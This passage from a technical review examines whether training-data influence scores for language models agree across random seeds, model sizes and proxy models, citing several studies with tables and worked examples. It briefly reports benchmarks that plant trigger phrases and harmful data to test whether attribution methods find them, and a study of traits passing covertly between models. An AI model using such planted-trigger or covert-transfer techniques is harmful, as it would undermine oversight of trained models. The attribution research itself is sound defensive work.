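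| BERT, fine-tuned on questions and answers | 0.19 | 0.84 | 92% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.72 | 85% |

The correlations between seeds come from retrained models, so they contain no scoring error. They are high for the two language models, so most of the response to a change of data in these experiments was the same across seeds. But both models started from fixed pretrained weights, which left less for the seed to change. Replacing half the data also has a much larger effect than removing one document, so the correlations cannot be applied to single documents.

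The low figure for the image network probably exaggerates the difference between runs. Every model had its own seed, so differences in output unrelated to the models' subsets added noise. In the GPT-2 experiment, Vary and colleagues used the same 20 seeds for every subset and subtracted each seed's average output, which removed this kind of variation.

The GPT-2 figures also suggest that the scores contain a lot of estimation error. Suppose each model's scores were exact for its own run and varied between runs as much as the retrained outputs did. An average over ten models would then correlate with the expected outputs at 1/√(1 + 0.39/10), or 0.98. Vary and colleagues averaged scores over ten models, using influence functions with EK-FAC, a common Hessian approximation. The five-seed LDS was 0.464, which the correction raises to only about 0.48. Real differences between runs are far too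 small to explain the gap between 0.48 and 0.98, so most of it must come from the method, including its assumption that the effects of individual examples add up.

Most of the mismatch that Bae and colleagues measured came from what influence functions estimate rather than from numerical error, so computing the same formula more precisely may not help much. Much of e is therefore systematic, and averaging over seeds removes e only to the extent that it varies from run to run.

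Vary and colleagues also model noise in the scores, and from as few as two models they can usually predict how much averaging over more models will improve the LDS. But this noise includes both the randomness of the trained model and random choices in the scoring method, so their analysis combines d with e. A method that described every run perfectly would still count as noisy if the runs differed.

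### Failures to find a known cause

Researchers can test for estimation error by planting or selecting data whose role they think they know. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models that they fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights. They compared two influence-function methods and the gradient dot product with representation similarity, which ranks examples by how much the model's activations on them resemble its activations on the query. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked example was of the expected kind for Llama 2.

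| What the top-ranked example should match | Best gradient-based method | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful response, half the data harmful | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful response, 25% harmful | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful response, 8% harmful | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| One of five emotions | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| One of ten grammatical transformations | 39.0% | 100% |
| One of ten types of arithmetic problem | 99.0% | 100% |
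| The only planted trigger phrase | 73.0% | 100% |
| One of five planted trigger phrases | 42.6% | 100% |

When 8 per cent of the data was harmful, the best gradient-based method did no better than picking an example at random. Li and colleagues concluded that influence functions perform poorly on large language models and offered three explanations.

The Hessian of a fine-tuned language model may have curvature in only a few directions. With damping, its inverse would then be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the influence function would reduce to a gradient dot product. The two kinds of method give similar results, which supports this explanation. But the argument fails for directions with curvature. With λ = 0.1, the damped inverse multiplies a flat direction by 10 and a direction with a curvature of 1 by only 0.91. Li and colleagues also illustrated the argument with random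 matrices instead of the Hessian of a language model.

They also found that the accuracy of influence functions fluctuated during fine-tuning, which makes it hard to choose a checkpoint. Their last explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in a model's weights do not track changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but the success rate of harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 with the harmful data. However, an influence function multiplies the change in the weights by the query's gradient, so it can predict very different effects for two changes of the same length if their directions differ.

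The experiments also assume that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the query. Li and colleagues tested this indirectly by fine-tuning on the examples each method selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, the examples selected by representation similarity produced better models, which suggests that the influence functions missed useful data. The study is two years old, covers only fine-tuning, and does not compare scores across seeds.

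### Retraining without the data

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to establish which data mattered before they examined the scores. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then retrained them from the same initial weights, with the data in a different order and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction. The filter missed some of these sentences, but removing the rest usually made the model worse at handling the construction. For words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, the largest model's accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence fell from 86 to 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

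The researchers then scored only the queries that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model did not. They ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and on its ungrammatical counterpart. The share of the top ten that contained the relevant construction varied widely between constructions. For the largest model, the best method reached 86 per cent for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself".

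They repeated the experiment with facts, removing sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. This lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, and only 52 facts in one model and 261 in another clearly depended on the removed sentences. At most 35 per cent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. The test is weaker for facts than for grammar, since most facts did not clearly depend on the removed sentences.

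Part of the shortfall must be estimation error. An example has only one actual effect on a given run, so when scoring methods disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues applied three methods to the same models and queries. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, performed best on all four grammatical constructions, TrackStar performed best on facts, and a plain comparison of gradients was the weakest overall.

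But many top-ranked sentences outside the target group were also relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to complete "The boy hurt himself", even though it contains no reflexive. A test that counts only the expected kind of example can therefore understate a method's accuracy, which also weakens Li and colleagues' case. An ordinary keyword search, which ignores the model, found reflexives every time. It relies on shared words, so its success isn't evidence of what any model learned from those examples.

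The experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues supports using scores to find relevant groups of sentences. They used a single seed, which they list as a limitation, so the experiment cannot show whether another run would have ranked the same sentences at the top.

### A report of stable rankings

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) report rankings that stay stable across seeds in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They trace individual components of a language model to training text, focusing on induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier. They restrict the influence function to the component's weights and measure how strongly the component promotes the right token in random sequences that repeat, instead of measuring the loss on a query.

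Retraining supported the influence scores. In models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, removing a set of high-scoring passages delayed the formation of induction heads, while removing the same number of random passages had almost no effect. Repeating the high-scoring passages made the heads form sooner. The heads eventually reached similar strength in either case, so the passages mainly affected when the heads formed.

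In an additional test, Chen and colleagues found that the top-ranked passages were highly consistent across random seeds. They describe the test as a check on incidental randomness in the procedure, but do not say whether they retrained the models or only recomputed the scores. They probably kept the same models and changed only the random choices involved in scoring, such as the test sequences. A model retrained from new initial weights may develop its induction heads in different places, so the researchers would have had to locate the heads again, and they mention no such step.

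If Chen and colleagues did not retrain the model, the result shows that the random part of e is small for these scores, but not how much the effects differ between runs or whether the scores share a bias. If they did retrain it, the result would be much more important, because it would suggest that data's influence on a well-defined mechanism is far steadier than its influence on a single answer.

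### Evidence that the effects differ

The best evidence for real differences comes from *MathaMAGICal*, where most scores were accurate for their own run but barely agreed across seeds. The lowest LDS for the larger model was 0.86. If each run's scores were that accurate and had independent errors, an observed correlation of 0.08 would imply a true correlation of 0.08/0.86², or about 0.11, so error of that size explains very little of the disagreement. This calculation assumes that the LDS, which measures accuracy for groups of text blocks, also applies to single blocks.

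K and Søgaard's leave-one-out results support the same conclusion, since retraining involves no scoring formula. But a small change can sometimes alter a run unpredictably, as when removing an image changes the batches that follow. The resulting difference is a real property of that run, but it would be misleading to describe it as something the network learned from the image.

An example's effect can also depend on what a model has already learned. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a small network that learned the properties of plants and animals. While the network was learning to distinguish animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about a sparrow, because both are animals. Later, when it was learning to distinguish mammals from birds, the dog example made its predictions about the sparrow worse. Leave-one-out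 retraining gave a similar pattern, so the change of sign was not an artefact of the scoring method.

Lee and colleagues compute influence during training by sampling many sets of weights near the current ones, favouring those that fit the data. They calculate the covariance between the loss on a training example and the loss on the query. If the two losses tend to fall together, giving the example more weight in training lowers the loss on the query. This measure, the Bayesian influence function, does not require the inverse Hessian.

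The covariance can change sign when a model moves from one stage of learning to the next. Suppose a share p of the sampled weights belongs to the old stage and the rest to the new one. The total covariance is the average covariance within the stages plus

p(1 − p) × (difference in the example's mean loss) × (difference in the query's mean loss)

Suppose the covariance within each stage is −0.1, and the mean loss falls between the stages by 2 for the example and by 1 for the query. When 99 per cent of the weights belong to the old stage, the total covariance is −0.1 + 0.0099 × 2, or about −0.08, so the example harms the query. When the weights are split equally between the two stages, the total is −0.1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.4, so the example helps. Once the transition is complete, the total returns to −0.1.

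Lee and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. At first, opening and closing brackets and similar marks each helped the models predict the others, but they began to interfere as the models learned to tell them apart. In a separate experiment, extra training on repeated patterns sped up the formation of induction heads much more if it happened as the heads began to form than if it happened earlier.

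These changes occur during one run, and Lee and colleagues did not compare seeds. But if two models pass through the same stages at different speeds, an example may help one and harm the other at the same training step. Model size could have the same effect by changing when each stage occurs. Comparing models at the same stage of learning, instead of after the same number of steps, might then restore some agreement.

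Adding up influence over a whole run may make the disagreement worse, because early help and later harm can cancel. Suppose an example lowers the query loss by 10 early in one run and raises it by 9 later, for a net decrease of 1. In another run, it lowers the loss by the same amount early but raises it by 10.5 later, for a net increase of 0.5. The total scores have opposite signs even though the two runs responded similarly at each stage.

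In a study of subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model could pick up a trait from a teacher model by training on data the teacher generated, mainly when the two shared a base model. The same data can therefore change one model and have little effect on another. The result concerns model-generated text, so it does not show how often this happens with human writing.

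### An experiment that would separate the two

To separate estimation error from real differences between models, researchers would have to retrain each model from its own seed with some data left out, then compare the results with that model's influence scores. They could train a small language model from scratch with 20 seeds and choose 200 random groups of documents, each making up 1 per cent of the data. For each seed, they would retrain the model 200 times, or 4,000 times in total, leaving out a different group each time and otherwise keeping the initial weights and batches the same.

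The table shows what they would find in the earlier example, where the shared effect has a variance of 1 and the rest of the score has a variance of 9. It assumes that document effects add up, so the correlations for groups match those for single documents.

| Comparison | If the rest is estimation error | If the rest is a real difference between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from two runs | 0.10 | 0.10 |
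| Scores from one run and retraining effects averaged over many seeds | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Scores and retraining effects from the same run | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Scores from one run and retraining effects from another | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Retraining effects from two runs | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Most published studies report one of the first two comparisons, which give the same result whether the disagreement is estimation error or a real difference between models. The last comparison is the most useful because it involves no scores. Repeating some runs unchanged would measure hardware noise, and recomputing scores on the same model would measure the random part of the estimation error.

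Vary and colleagues have published the outputs of 8,000 GPT-2 models fine-tuned on 400 subsets, with the same 20 seeds for each subset. Their data nearly allow the last comparison, but changing the subset also changed the contents of the batches, and all the models started from the same pretrained weights.

Running the experiment on models of two sizes would show whether size matters. If retraining effects correlated at 0.5 both between seeds at the same size and between sizes, the corrected correlation would be 1.0 and size would make no difference. If the correlation between sizes were only 0.1, the corrected correlation would be 0.2, and even with better scoring, the small model could not predict well how single groups of documents affect the large one.

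## Do models agree on kinds of text when they disagree on single documents?

The same kinds of text can be influential for two language models even when the models' influence scores for individual documents are unrelated. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found almost no correlation between the scores of individual documents for a model with 7 billion parameters and for one with 35 billion. But the top-ranked documents for both models came disproportionately from the same sources, such as the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

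If models generally agree on kinds of text but disagree on single documents, part of the dispute over influence scores is about whether to compare them by category or by document. Two models' scores for broad categories might agree because both models learned the same things from the same data, or merely because text about mathematics resembles questions about mathematics.

### Five million documents and two models

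Ruis and colleagues wanted to know whether language models answer simple mathematics questions by retrieving answers they have seen or by applying a general procedure. They used two models from Cohere's Command R series, both trained on the same data. They drew 5 million passages of 512 tokens from that data, six from every training batch. They then used EK-FAC influence functions to score each passage for 80 questions per model. Half the questions asked for facts, and half required a calculation, such as the slope of a line through two points. Both models received the same 20 slope questions and 16 of the same factual questions.

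For these 36 questions, the Pearson correlation between the two models' scores averaged 0.02. Across 5 million independent passages, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.0004, so the two sets of scores are probably related, though only weakly. One model's scores explain only 0.04 per cent of the variation in the other's. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the models would put two random passages in the same order 50.6 per cent of the time.

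Size is only one possible reason for the low correlation. Ruis and colleagues had one model of each size, so they could not measure how well two 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds would agree. Without that measurement, nobody can correct the 0.02 correlation for noise. The models also wrote their own answers, which often differed. Because the scores measure influence on the whole answer, including its step-by-step working, they often measured influence on different texts. The researchers also made sure that each model got half of the factual questions wrong, so one model may have been right where the other was wrong.

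The approximations also differed slightly, because Ruis and colleagues saved memory by dividing the matrices behind EK-FAC into two blocks for the smaller model and four for the larger. On GPT-2, scores computed with these shortcuts had correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 with scores computed without them, so the shortcuts probably explain little of the disagreement. Other errors may be larger. In the 35-billion-parameter model, one reasoning question had its influence more concentrated at the top of the ranking than any other reasoning question, yet its top-ranked passage was unrelated to it.

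Within each model, scores for different questions of the same mathematical type were often clearly correlated, most strongly for the larger model's slope questions. Shared errors could explain some of this correlation, because scores for two slope questions in one model depend on the same passage gradients and the same estimate of the Hessian. A new training seed would change the gradients and the Hessian, and correlation within one model cannot show how that would affect the scores. The correlation is therefore not enough to establish that the scores are reliable or that the models really differ.

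### The same sources at the top

To find out which kinds of text were influential, Ruis and colleagues counted the sources of the 50 highest-ranked passages for each question and divided each source's share by its share of the training data. A result of 1 means the source appears as often as it would in a random sample. For this analysis, they first divided each passage's score by the length of its gradient, which reduces the advantage of passages with unusually large gradients.

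| Type of question | Source | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | StackExchange | 50 | 62 |
| Reasoning | Math and Trivia | 24 | 21 |
| Factual | Math and Trivia | 27 | 16 |
| Factual | Wikipedia | 5 | 6 |

The figures come from an appendix. The main text describes StackExchange as about ten times overrepresented in the top portions of the rankings, but gives no cutoff. In both the appendix and the main text, the same sources rank highly for both models, and the rankings differ between the two types of question in the same way.

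Two models can agree on kinds of text without ranking any of the same documents highly. Suppose a source supplies 50,000 of the 5 million passages, or 1 per cent, and each model has 25 passages from that source in its top 50. The source is then 50 times overrepresented in both top 50s. If each model's 25 were drawn at random from the source, the two sets would share only 0.0125 passages on average.

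There is some evidence that the models shared documents at the very top of their rankings. Among the top 100 passages for the slope questions, Ruis and colleagues found 20 that show how to calculate a slope, 7 in code and 13 in mathematical notation. Eighteen appeared in the smaller model's rankings and eight in the larger model's, so at least six appeared in both. Each model's 20 top-100 lists contain at most 2,000 different passages, and two random selections of that size would share fewer than one on average. The overlap could still arise because both models rank texts about slopes highly and the sample contains few of them. It is also compatible with the correlation of 0.02, because a handful of passages has little effect on a correlation computed over 5 million.

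The agreement on sources is harder to interpret because the sources overrepresented among the most helpful passages were overrepresented almost as much among the most harmful ones. StackExchange passages therefore tended to have strong effects on the reasoning questions, but the source did not indicate whether a passage helped or harmed.

A source can be overrepresented among both the highest and the lowest scores in two models even if the models agree on nothing else. Suppose that scores average zero everywhere but vary ten times as much for passages from one source as for the rest, and that the two models' scores are independent. If that source supplies 1 per cent of the passages, it will fill practically the whole top 50 and bottom 50 in both models. It will be overrepresented about 100 times at each end, even though the correlation between the models' scores is zero. Averaging the scores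 within each source would not reveal any agreement either, because all the averages are close to zero. The models share only the strength of the effects, which could be detected by correlating the absolute values of the scores.

As a control, Ruis and colleagues also wrote questions that look like the reasoning questions but contain the answer, such as one that states the slope of a line and then asks for it. Code and StackExchange were overrepresented for these questions too, though scientific papers were less overrepresented than for the real reasoning questions. Much of the pattern therefore follows the subject and style of the question rather than the reasoning it requires. The correlations between questions of the same type mostly disappeared in the control, so they are better evidence of a shared procedure than the sources are.

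Smaller experiments give the method some causal support. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples. When they retrained it without the 2,000 highest-scoring examples, its accuracy fell to 38 per cent, compared with 57 per cent when they removed 2,000 at random. They did not retrain either model without a source such as StackExchange, so the overrepresentation of StackExchange in the pretraining results remains an association.

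### Larger models and more abstract text

The idea that models of different sizes learn from different kinds of text comes largely from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023), which compared four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the most influential passages often shared a few words with the query but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the largest model, the most influential passages were more often related to the query in theme or reasoning, even when the wording differed. Influence also carried over between languages more strongly in the larger models.

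Small and large models could favor different documents from the same source, which would lower the correlation between documents' scores without changing which sources are influential. For example, a small model might give a high score to a StackExchange post that repeats the numbers in a question, while a large one gives a high score to another StackExchange post that explains the method with other numbers. The slope questions in Ruis and colleagues' experiment loosely fit this account. The smaller model's rankings contained 18 slope passages, which appeared 38 times in total, while the larger model's contained only 8, which appeared 51 times, so the larger model's rankings reused a few general explanations for many questions.

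Grosse and colleagues observed the change with size by reading highly ranked passages for selected queries, with one trained model at each size. They did not measure how much the top passages would change with a new seed. The increase in abstraction is less likely to be an accident of one run because it appears as a trend across four sizes, but the trend cannot show how much of the disagreement on a particular passage comes from size.

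### Subject areas across seeds and sizes

More recent work has compared runs that differ only in seed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and 12 runs from PolyPythias, a collection of Pythia models retrained with different seeds. Each run has 154 public checkpoints.

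Their score has a different target from those of Ruis and colleagues. It measures how far an example moves the model towards the weights with which that run eventually ends, instead of its effect on an answer. If a training step changes the weights by Δ, and the remaining path from the current weights to the final ones is p, the step's contribution is the reduction in squared distance:

‖p‖² − ‖p − Δ‖² = 2Δ · p − ‖Δ‖²

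If a model's only weight is currently 0 and will be 3 at the end of training, a step to 1 reduces the squared distance from the final value from 9 to 4 and contributes 5. A step to −1 increases the squared distance to 16 and contributes −7. Nishida and colleagues divided each step among the examples in its batch. Because the public checkpoints do not cover every step, they treated all the examples between two checkpoints as if the model had processed them with the earlier checkpoint's weights. On the smallest model, the Spearman correlation between these estimates and the exact values was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late.

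They then sampled 100 passages from each of 26 subject areas between successive checkpoints, and counted how many from each area reached the top or bottom 5 per cent. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, science and computing passages were common among the lowest contributors in the first half of training and became more common among the highest later, while literature passages shifted in the opposite direction.

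The patterns varied with model size but were very similar across runs of the same size with different seeds. This held for all three runs with 160 million parameters and for two of the three with 410 million. The third 410-million run had failed during training, with sudden spikes in the loss. In further tests at 160 million parameters, changing only the initial weights left the patterns nearly the same, while changing only the data order altered them slightly more.

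This is the best evidence that kinds of text can matter similarly across seeds, but it is less exact than a correlation. Nishida and colleagues judged the similarity from plotted curves, which are averages over ten successive intervals. Each interval contributes 130 passages to the top 5 per cent, so each point on a curve summarises about 1,300 passages, and the averaging removes much of the random variation before the runs are compared. They did not compare scores for single passages across seeds. Their results therefore show agreement on subject areas, but not that this agreement is stronger than agreement on single passages.

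The result also depends on how influence is defined. When Nishida and colleagues measured distance to the weights at step 30,000 instead of the final weights at step 143,000, the new scores for the same passages in the same run had an average Spearman correlation of −0.55 with the originals. With step 140,000, the correlation was 0.997. They also tried a version of TracIn that measures the effect on held-out text. Its highest-scoring subject areas depended on the subject of that text, and the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear. Runs with different seeds can therefore follow similar paths to their final weights while a subject area's influence on a given answer follows a different pattern.

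Agreement was weaker between model sizes than between seeds. In models with at least 410 million parameters, science and computing became less common among the lowest contributors as training went on, but in the two smallest models they became more common towards the end. Among the highest contributors, no single trend held for all six sizes. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through the same phases more slowly. If so, comparing models after the same number of steps would make them look more different than they are, even by subject area.

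### How much grouping helps

Bouadi and colleagues used the same set of scores to measure stability for single items and for groups. A program generated their 5,000 synthetic training tasks and recorded how it made each one, for example whether it had removed some values, added a hidden common cause, or planted a shortcut (a misleading clue to the right answer). They averaged the scores of tasks that shared one of these mechanisms, then compared the rankings of mechanisms across seeds and checkpoints.

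| Method | Stability, single tasks | Stability, mechanisms | Overrepresentation of shortcut tasks at the top | Extra harm from removing top shortcut tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.60 | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.023 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.008 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.002 |

The stability figures are average Spearman correlations, and grouping raised all of them slightly. The paper's introduction reports a gain from 0.82 to 0.86 without naming the method. The comparisons mix seeds with checkpoints, so the table does not show how much grouping would improve agreement between newly seeded runs alone. The single-task scores were also already stable before grouping, unlike the document scores of large language models.

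Grouping passages helps because the deviations in their individual scores largely cancel in an average, though only if they are independent. Small and large models can agree on whole datasets for the same reason, even when their passage scores differ. But a seed might make a model rely more on code in general, which would shift the scores of all code passages together, and averaging over more of them would not remove that shift.

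Let b be the share of the variance that comes from an effect common to a group and to both runs. Let g be the share that is common to the group but different in each run, and u the share that is specific to each example and run. For groups of n examples, the correlation between the two runs' averages is

b / (b + g + u/n)

In the earlier calculation for passages grouped by source, b was 0.05 and g was zero, and averages of 1,000 passages had a correlation of 0.98. If g is 0.01 and u is 0.94, the correlation between single scores is still 0.05, but the correlation between group averages falls to 0.82, and no group size would raise it above 0.83. This limit comes from a run-specific change that accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance and would be invisible in the scores of single documents.

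Something similar may explain why grouping by mechanism raised stability so little in Bouadi and colleagues' experiment. If the tasks' deviations were independent and the mechanisms differed clearly in importance, averaging over hundreds of tasks should have produced almost the same ranking of mechanisms in every run. Either tasks that shared a mechanism gained or lost influence together from one run to the next, or several mechanisms had such similar averages that small changes reordered them.

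### What a category leaves out

The last two columns of the table show that the method that finds more of the right kind of data may not find the data that matters most. For a model tested on data with misleading shortcuts, TracIn put more shortcut tasks in its top 5 per cent than influence functions did. Bouadi and colleagues then removed each method's highest-ranked shortcut tasks, retrained the model, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random shortcut tasks. Relative to random removal, removing the tasks chosen by influence functions did more damage than removing those chosen by TracIn.

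Every task in this comparison had the same kind of origin, so origin could not have predicted which removals would do the most harm. Across whole rankings, the mechanisms were only weakly related to influence. A task with the mechanism matching the behaviour under study outranked a task without it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Averaging scores over a broad category removes the differences between individual documents, which are needed to answer a question about one of them. Suppose the correlation of 0.02 between the two Command R models came entirely from differences between sources. The two models' averages for large sources would then agree closely, but their scores within each source would be unrelated. A stable score for novels in general would be the same for every novel, so a writer could not use it to learn about the influence of her own.

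However, a book is a group of passages. At 512 tokens per passage, a book of 100,000 words contains about 250. Suppose an effect common to the book's passages and to both models made up 1 per cent of the variance in passage scores, and the rest was independent. The correlation between the two models' scores would then be 0.01 for passages and about 0.72 for whole books. Scores for whole books could therefore be fairly stable even when passage scores look like noise, as long as the seed does not shift the scores of whole books up or down. None of the experiments described so far has measured this.

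The choice of categories also matters, because a convenient label may not match what a model treats as similar. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) examined which training examples resemble each other most under different attribution methods. Comparing gradients or a model's internal activations sometimes placed refusals of unsafe requests beside answers about a model's knowledge cutoff. The topics differ, but both teach a model how to respond when it should not simply carry out the task. In the mathematics data, similar examples often shared a way of breaking a problem into steps. Sorting text by subject would separate some of these examples, and averages over subjects might then hide an effect that two models share.

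### Agreement on pairs

An analyst may need to know only which of two documents mattered more, not a full ranking or a category. Schoenegger and Roth argue that methods whose full rankings have almost no correlation can still agree on which document in a pair mattered more. They compared 12 attribution methods on seven language models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on five datasets. They scored 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and dataset.

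Simple gradient products and a method that uses the Hessian had negligible rank correlation. Yet the scores from one often predicted which of two random documents the other would rank higher. Only methods of the same general type, such as two that use gradients, consistently predicted each other's pairwise rankings with over 75 per cent accuracy. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that agreement on relative importance explains why methods with different rankings can perform similarly in practice.

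For random pairs of documents, how often two models agree on the order is nearly the same measure as the correlation between their scores, since agreement on 80 per cent of pairs is by definition a Kendall correlation of 0.6. The models in Ruis and colleagues' experiment had a correlation of 0.02, so they would probably agree on the order of random pairs little more often than chance.

The apparent contradiction probably comes from how Schoenegger and Roth tested prediction. For each query, they fitted a separate logistic regression that predicts one method's choice from the difference between the other method's scores. The regression fits both the direction and the strength of the relationship, so a method that puts every pair in the opposite order counts as a perfect predictor. Suppose two methods agree on 80 per cent of pairs for half the queries and on 20 per cent for the other half.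 Their average Kendall correlation is 0, but the regressions are right 80 per cent of the time for every query.

Two methods can therefore reach high accuracy on this test even if they order documents in opposite ways for many queries. Counting how often the fitted direction was negative would show whether this happened. Schoenegger and Roth also compared methods on the same model, not scores from different models. They found that largely the same methods resembled each other across model families and sizes, but this doesn't show whether two models give the same document a similar score.

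### Comparing every level in the same runs

The evidence that models agree on kinds of text comes from two studies. One compared two model sizes but used only one seed. The other used several seeds but did not report scores for single passages across them. Neither study used a measure of reliability to compare the same language models on single passages as well as on kinds of text.

The public PolyPythia runs would allow such a comparison without new pretraining. Researchers could score the same passages against the same questions and answers for every model, using several seeds at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The sample should include all the passages from several books and websites. They could then correlate the scores for single passages, whole books and whole sources, first between seeds and then between sizes. Subtracting each source's average before correlating the book scores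 would show whether the models agree on particular books or only on the value of books in general.

These correlations would not show whether a book affected the models' answers or only resembled them, because a score that depended only on the book's topic would also be stable at every level. To find out, the researchers would have to retrain some of the models without a high-scoring book and, separately, without an equal amount of low-scoring text on the same topic. If both removals changed the answers by the same amount, the stable scores would reflect the topic rather than the specific book.

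## Does data chosen with one model have the same effect on another?

A proxy model's influence scores can differ from the target model's and still predict how the target will respond to a change in its training data. Researchers can test this directly by choosing data with the proxy, training the target on it and measuring the result. For an outsider, that result matters more than whether the two models' scores agree.

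### Five levels of access

Zhang and colleagues considered what outsiders could do with different amounts of information about a private model. They distinguished knowing the architecture family, such as transformers or residual networks (whose layers add their output to their input), from knowing detailed settings such as the number and width of layers.

| What the outsider knows or can do | Example | Way to get scores |
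|---|---|---|
| Knows the family and can query the model | GPT-3 | Train a proxy of the same family, with or without the target's outputs as a guide |
| Knows the family only | A model described in a blog post | Train a proxy of the same family |
| Can only query the model | The music generator Suno | Guess a family and use the target's outputs as a guide |
| Neither | A bank's internal risk model | Guess a family from the task |
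| Knows the family and settings, but has no trained model | A large model before training | Use an untrained network |

They tested these strategies on three targets: ResNet-9, a small residual network that tells cats from dogs; a Music Transformer that generates piano music; and GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They trained each proxy on the target's data and computed TRAK scores, averaging over ten models, or five for GPT-2. They then calculated the LDS from 50 retrainings of the target on random halves of the data. In the last column of the table, the proxy was also trained to imitate the target's output probabilities (distillation).

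| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS | LDS with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| ResNet-9 | Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| ResNet-9 | Narrower ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| ResNet-9 | Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-9 | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
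| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| ResNet-9 | Simple fully connected network | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same, 6 layers | 1 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same, 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same, 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
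| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| GPT-2 | 3-million-parameter GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size. They think an outsider who knows the target model's architecture family can guess its other settings without much loss, but one who has to guess the family will usually fail, even with access to the model's outputs.

### Is architecture what matters most?

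Much of the table fits this conclusion. TinyResNet has about a quarter as many weights as the plain convolutional network but a clearly higher LDS. The narrow image networks that Khaddaj and colleagues used successfully as proxies also had the same design as their target.

ResNet-18 is an exception. It is a residual network, so it belongs to the target's family by Zhang and colleagues' definition, yet it did worse than the plain convolutional network, which has no residual connections and about one-fortieth as many weights. They explain that the deeper ResNet-9 is closer in structure to the target than ResNet-18 is. That may be true, but someone who knew only that the target was a residual network would have had no reason to choose one over the other, and the choice changed the LDS from 0.28 to 0.10.

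The Music Transformer results raise a similar doubt. Going from six layers to three barely lowered the LDS, but going from six to nine lowered it by more than a third, although the layers were otherwise identical. So a wrong guess about depth can lower the LDS substantially even when the model family is right.

Values may be low because ResNet-18 responds to data differently from ResNet-9, or because TRAK works poorly on ResNet-18 itself. Retraining ResNet-18 on random subsets and testing its scores against its own outputs could separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues retrained only the targets. They also trained every proxy in a group for the same number of passes through the data, which may have suited some networks better than others.

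The GPT-2 results are also less general than they seem. DistilGPT2 is a shortened version of GPT-2 trained to imitate it, so the two models are unusually similar. The 3-million-parameter model is a harder test because it differs from GPT-2 in pretraining text (simple stories) as well as size. It achieved about 60 per cent of GPT-2's LDS.

### Same outputs, different gradients

Zhang and colleagues confirmed that distillation made the proxies' outputs more like the target's, but it hardly improved the scores. The largest gain was 0.03, for the narrower ResNet-9, and several proxies' scores got slightly worse.

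Two models can give the same answer to every input and still be affected differently by the same training example. Suppose one model has a single weight θ and answers θx to any input x. Another model has two weights, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and both happen to equal θ. Training the first model on an example with x = 1 also changes its answer to x = −2, because both answers use the same weight. Training the second model on that example leaves its answer to x = −2 unchanged. Querying the two models before this training would not reveal the difference.

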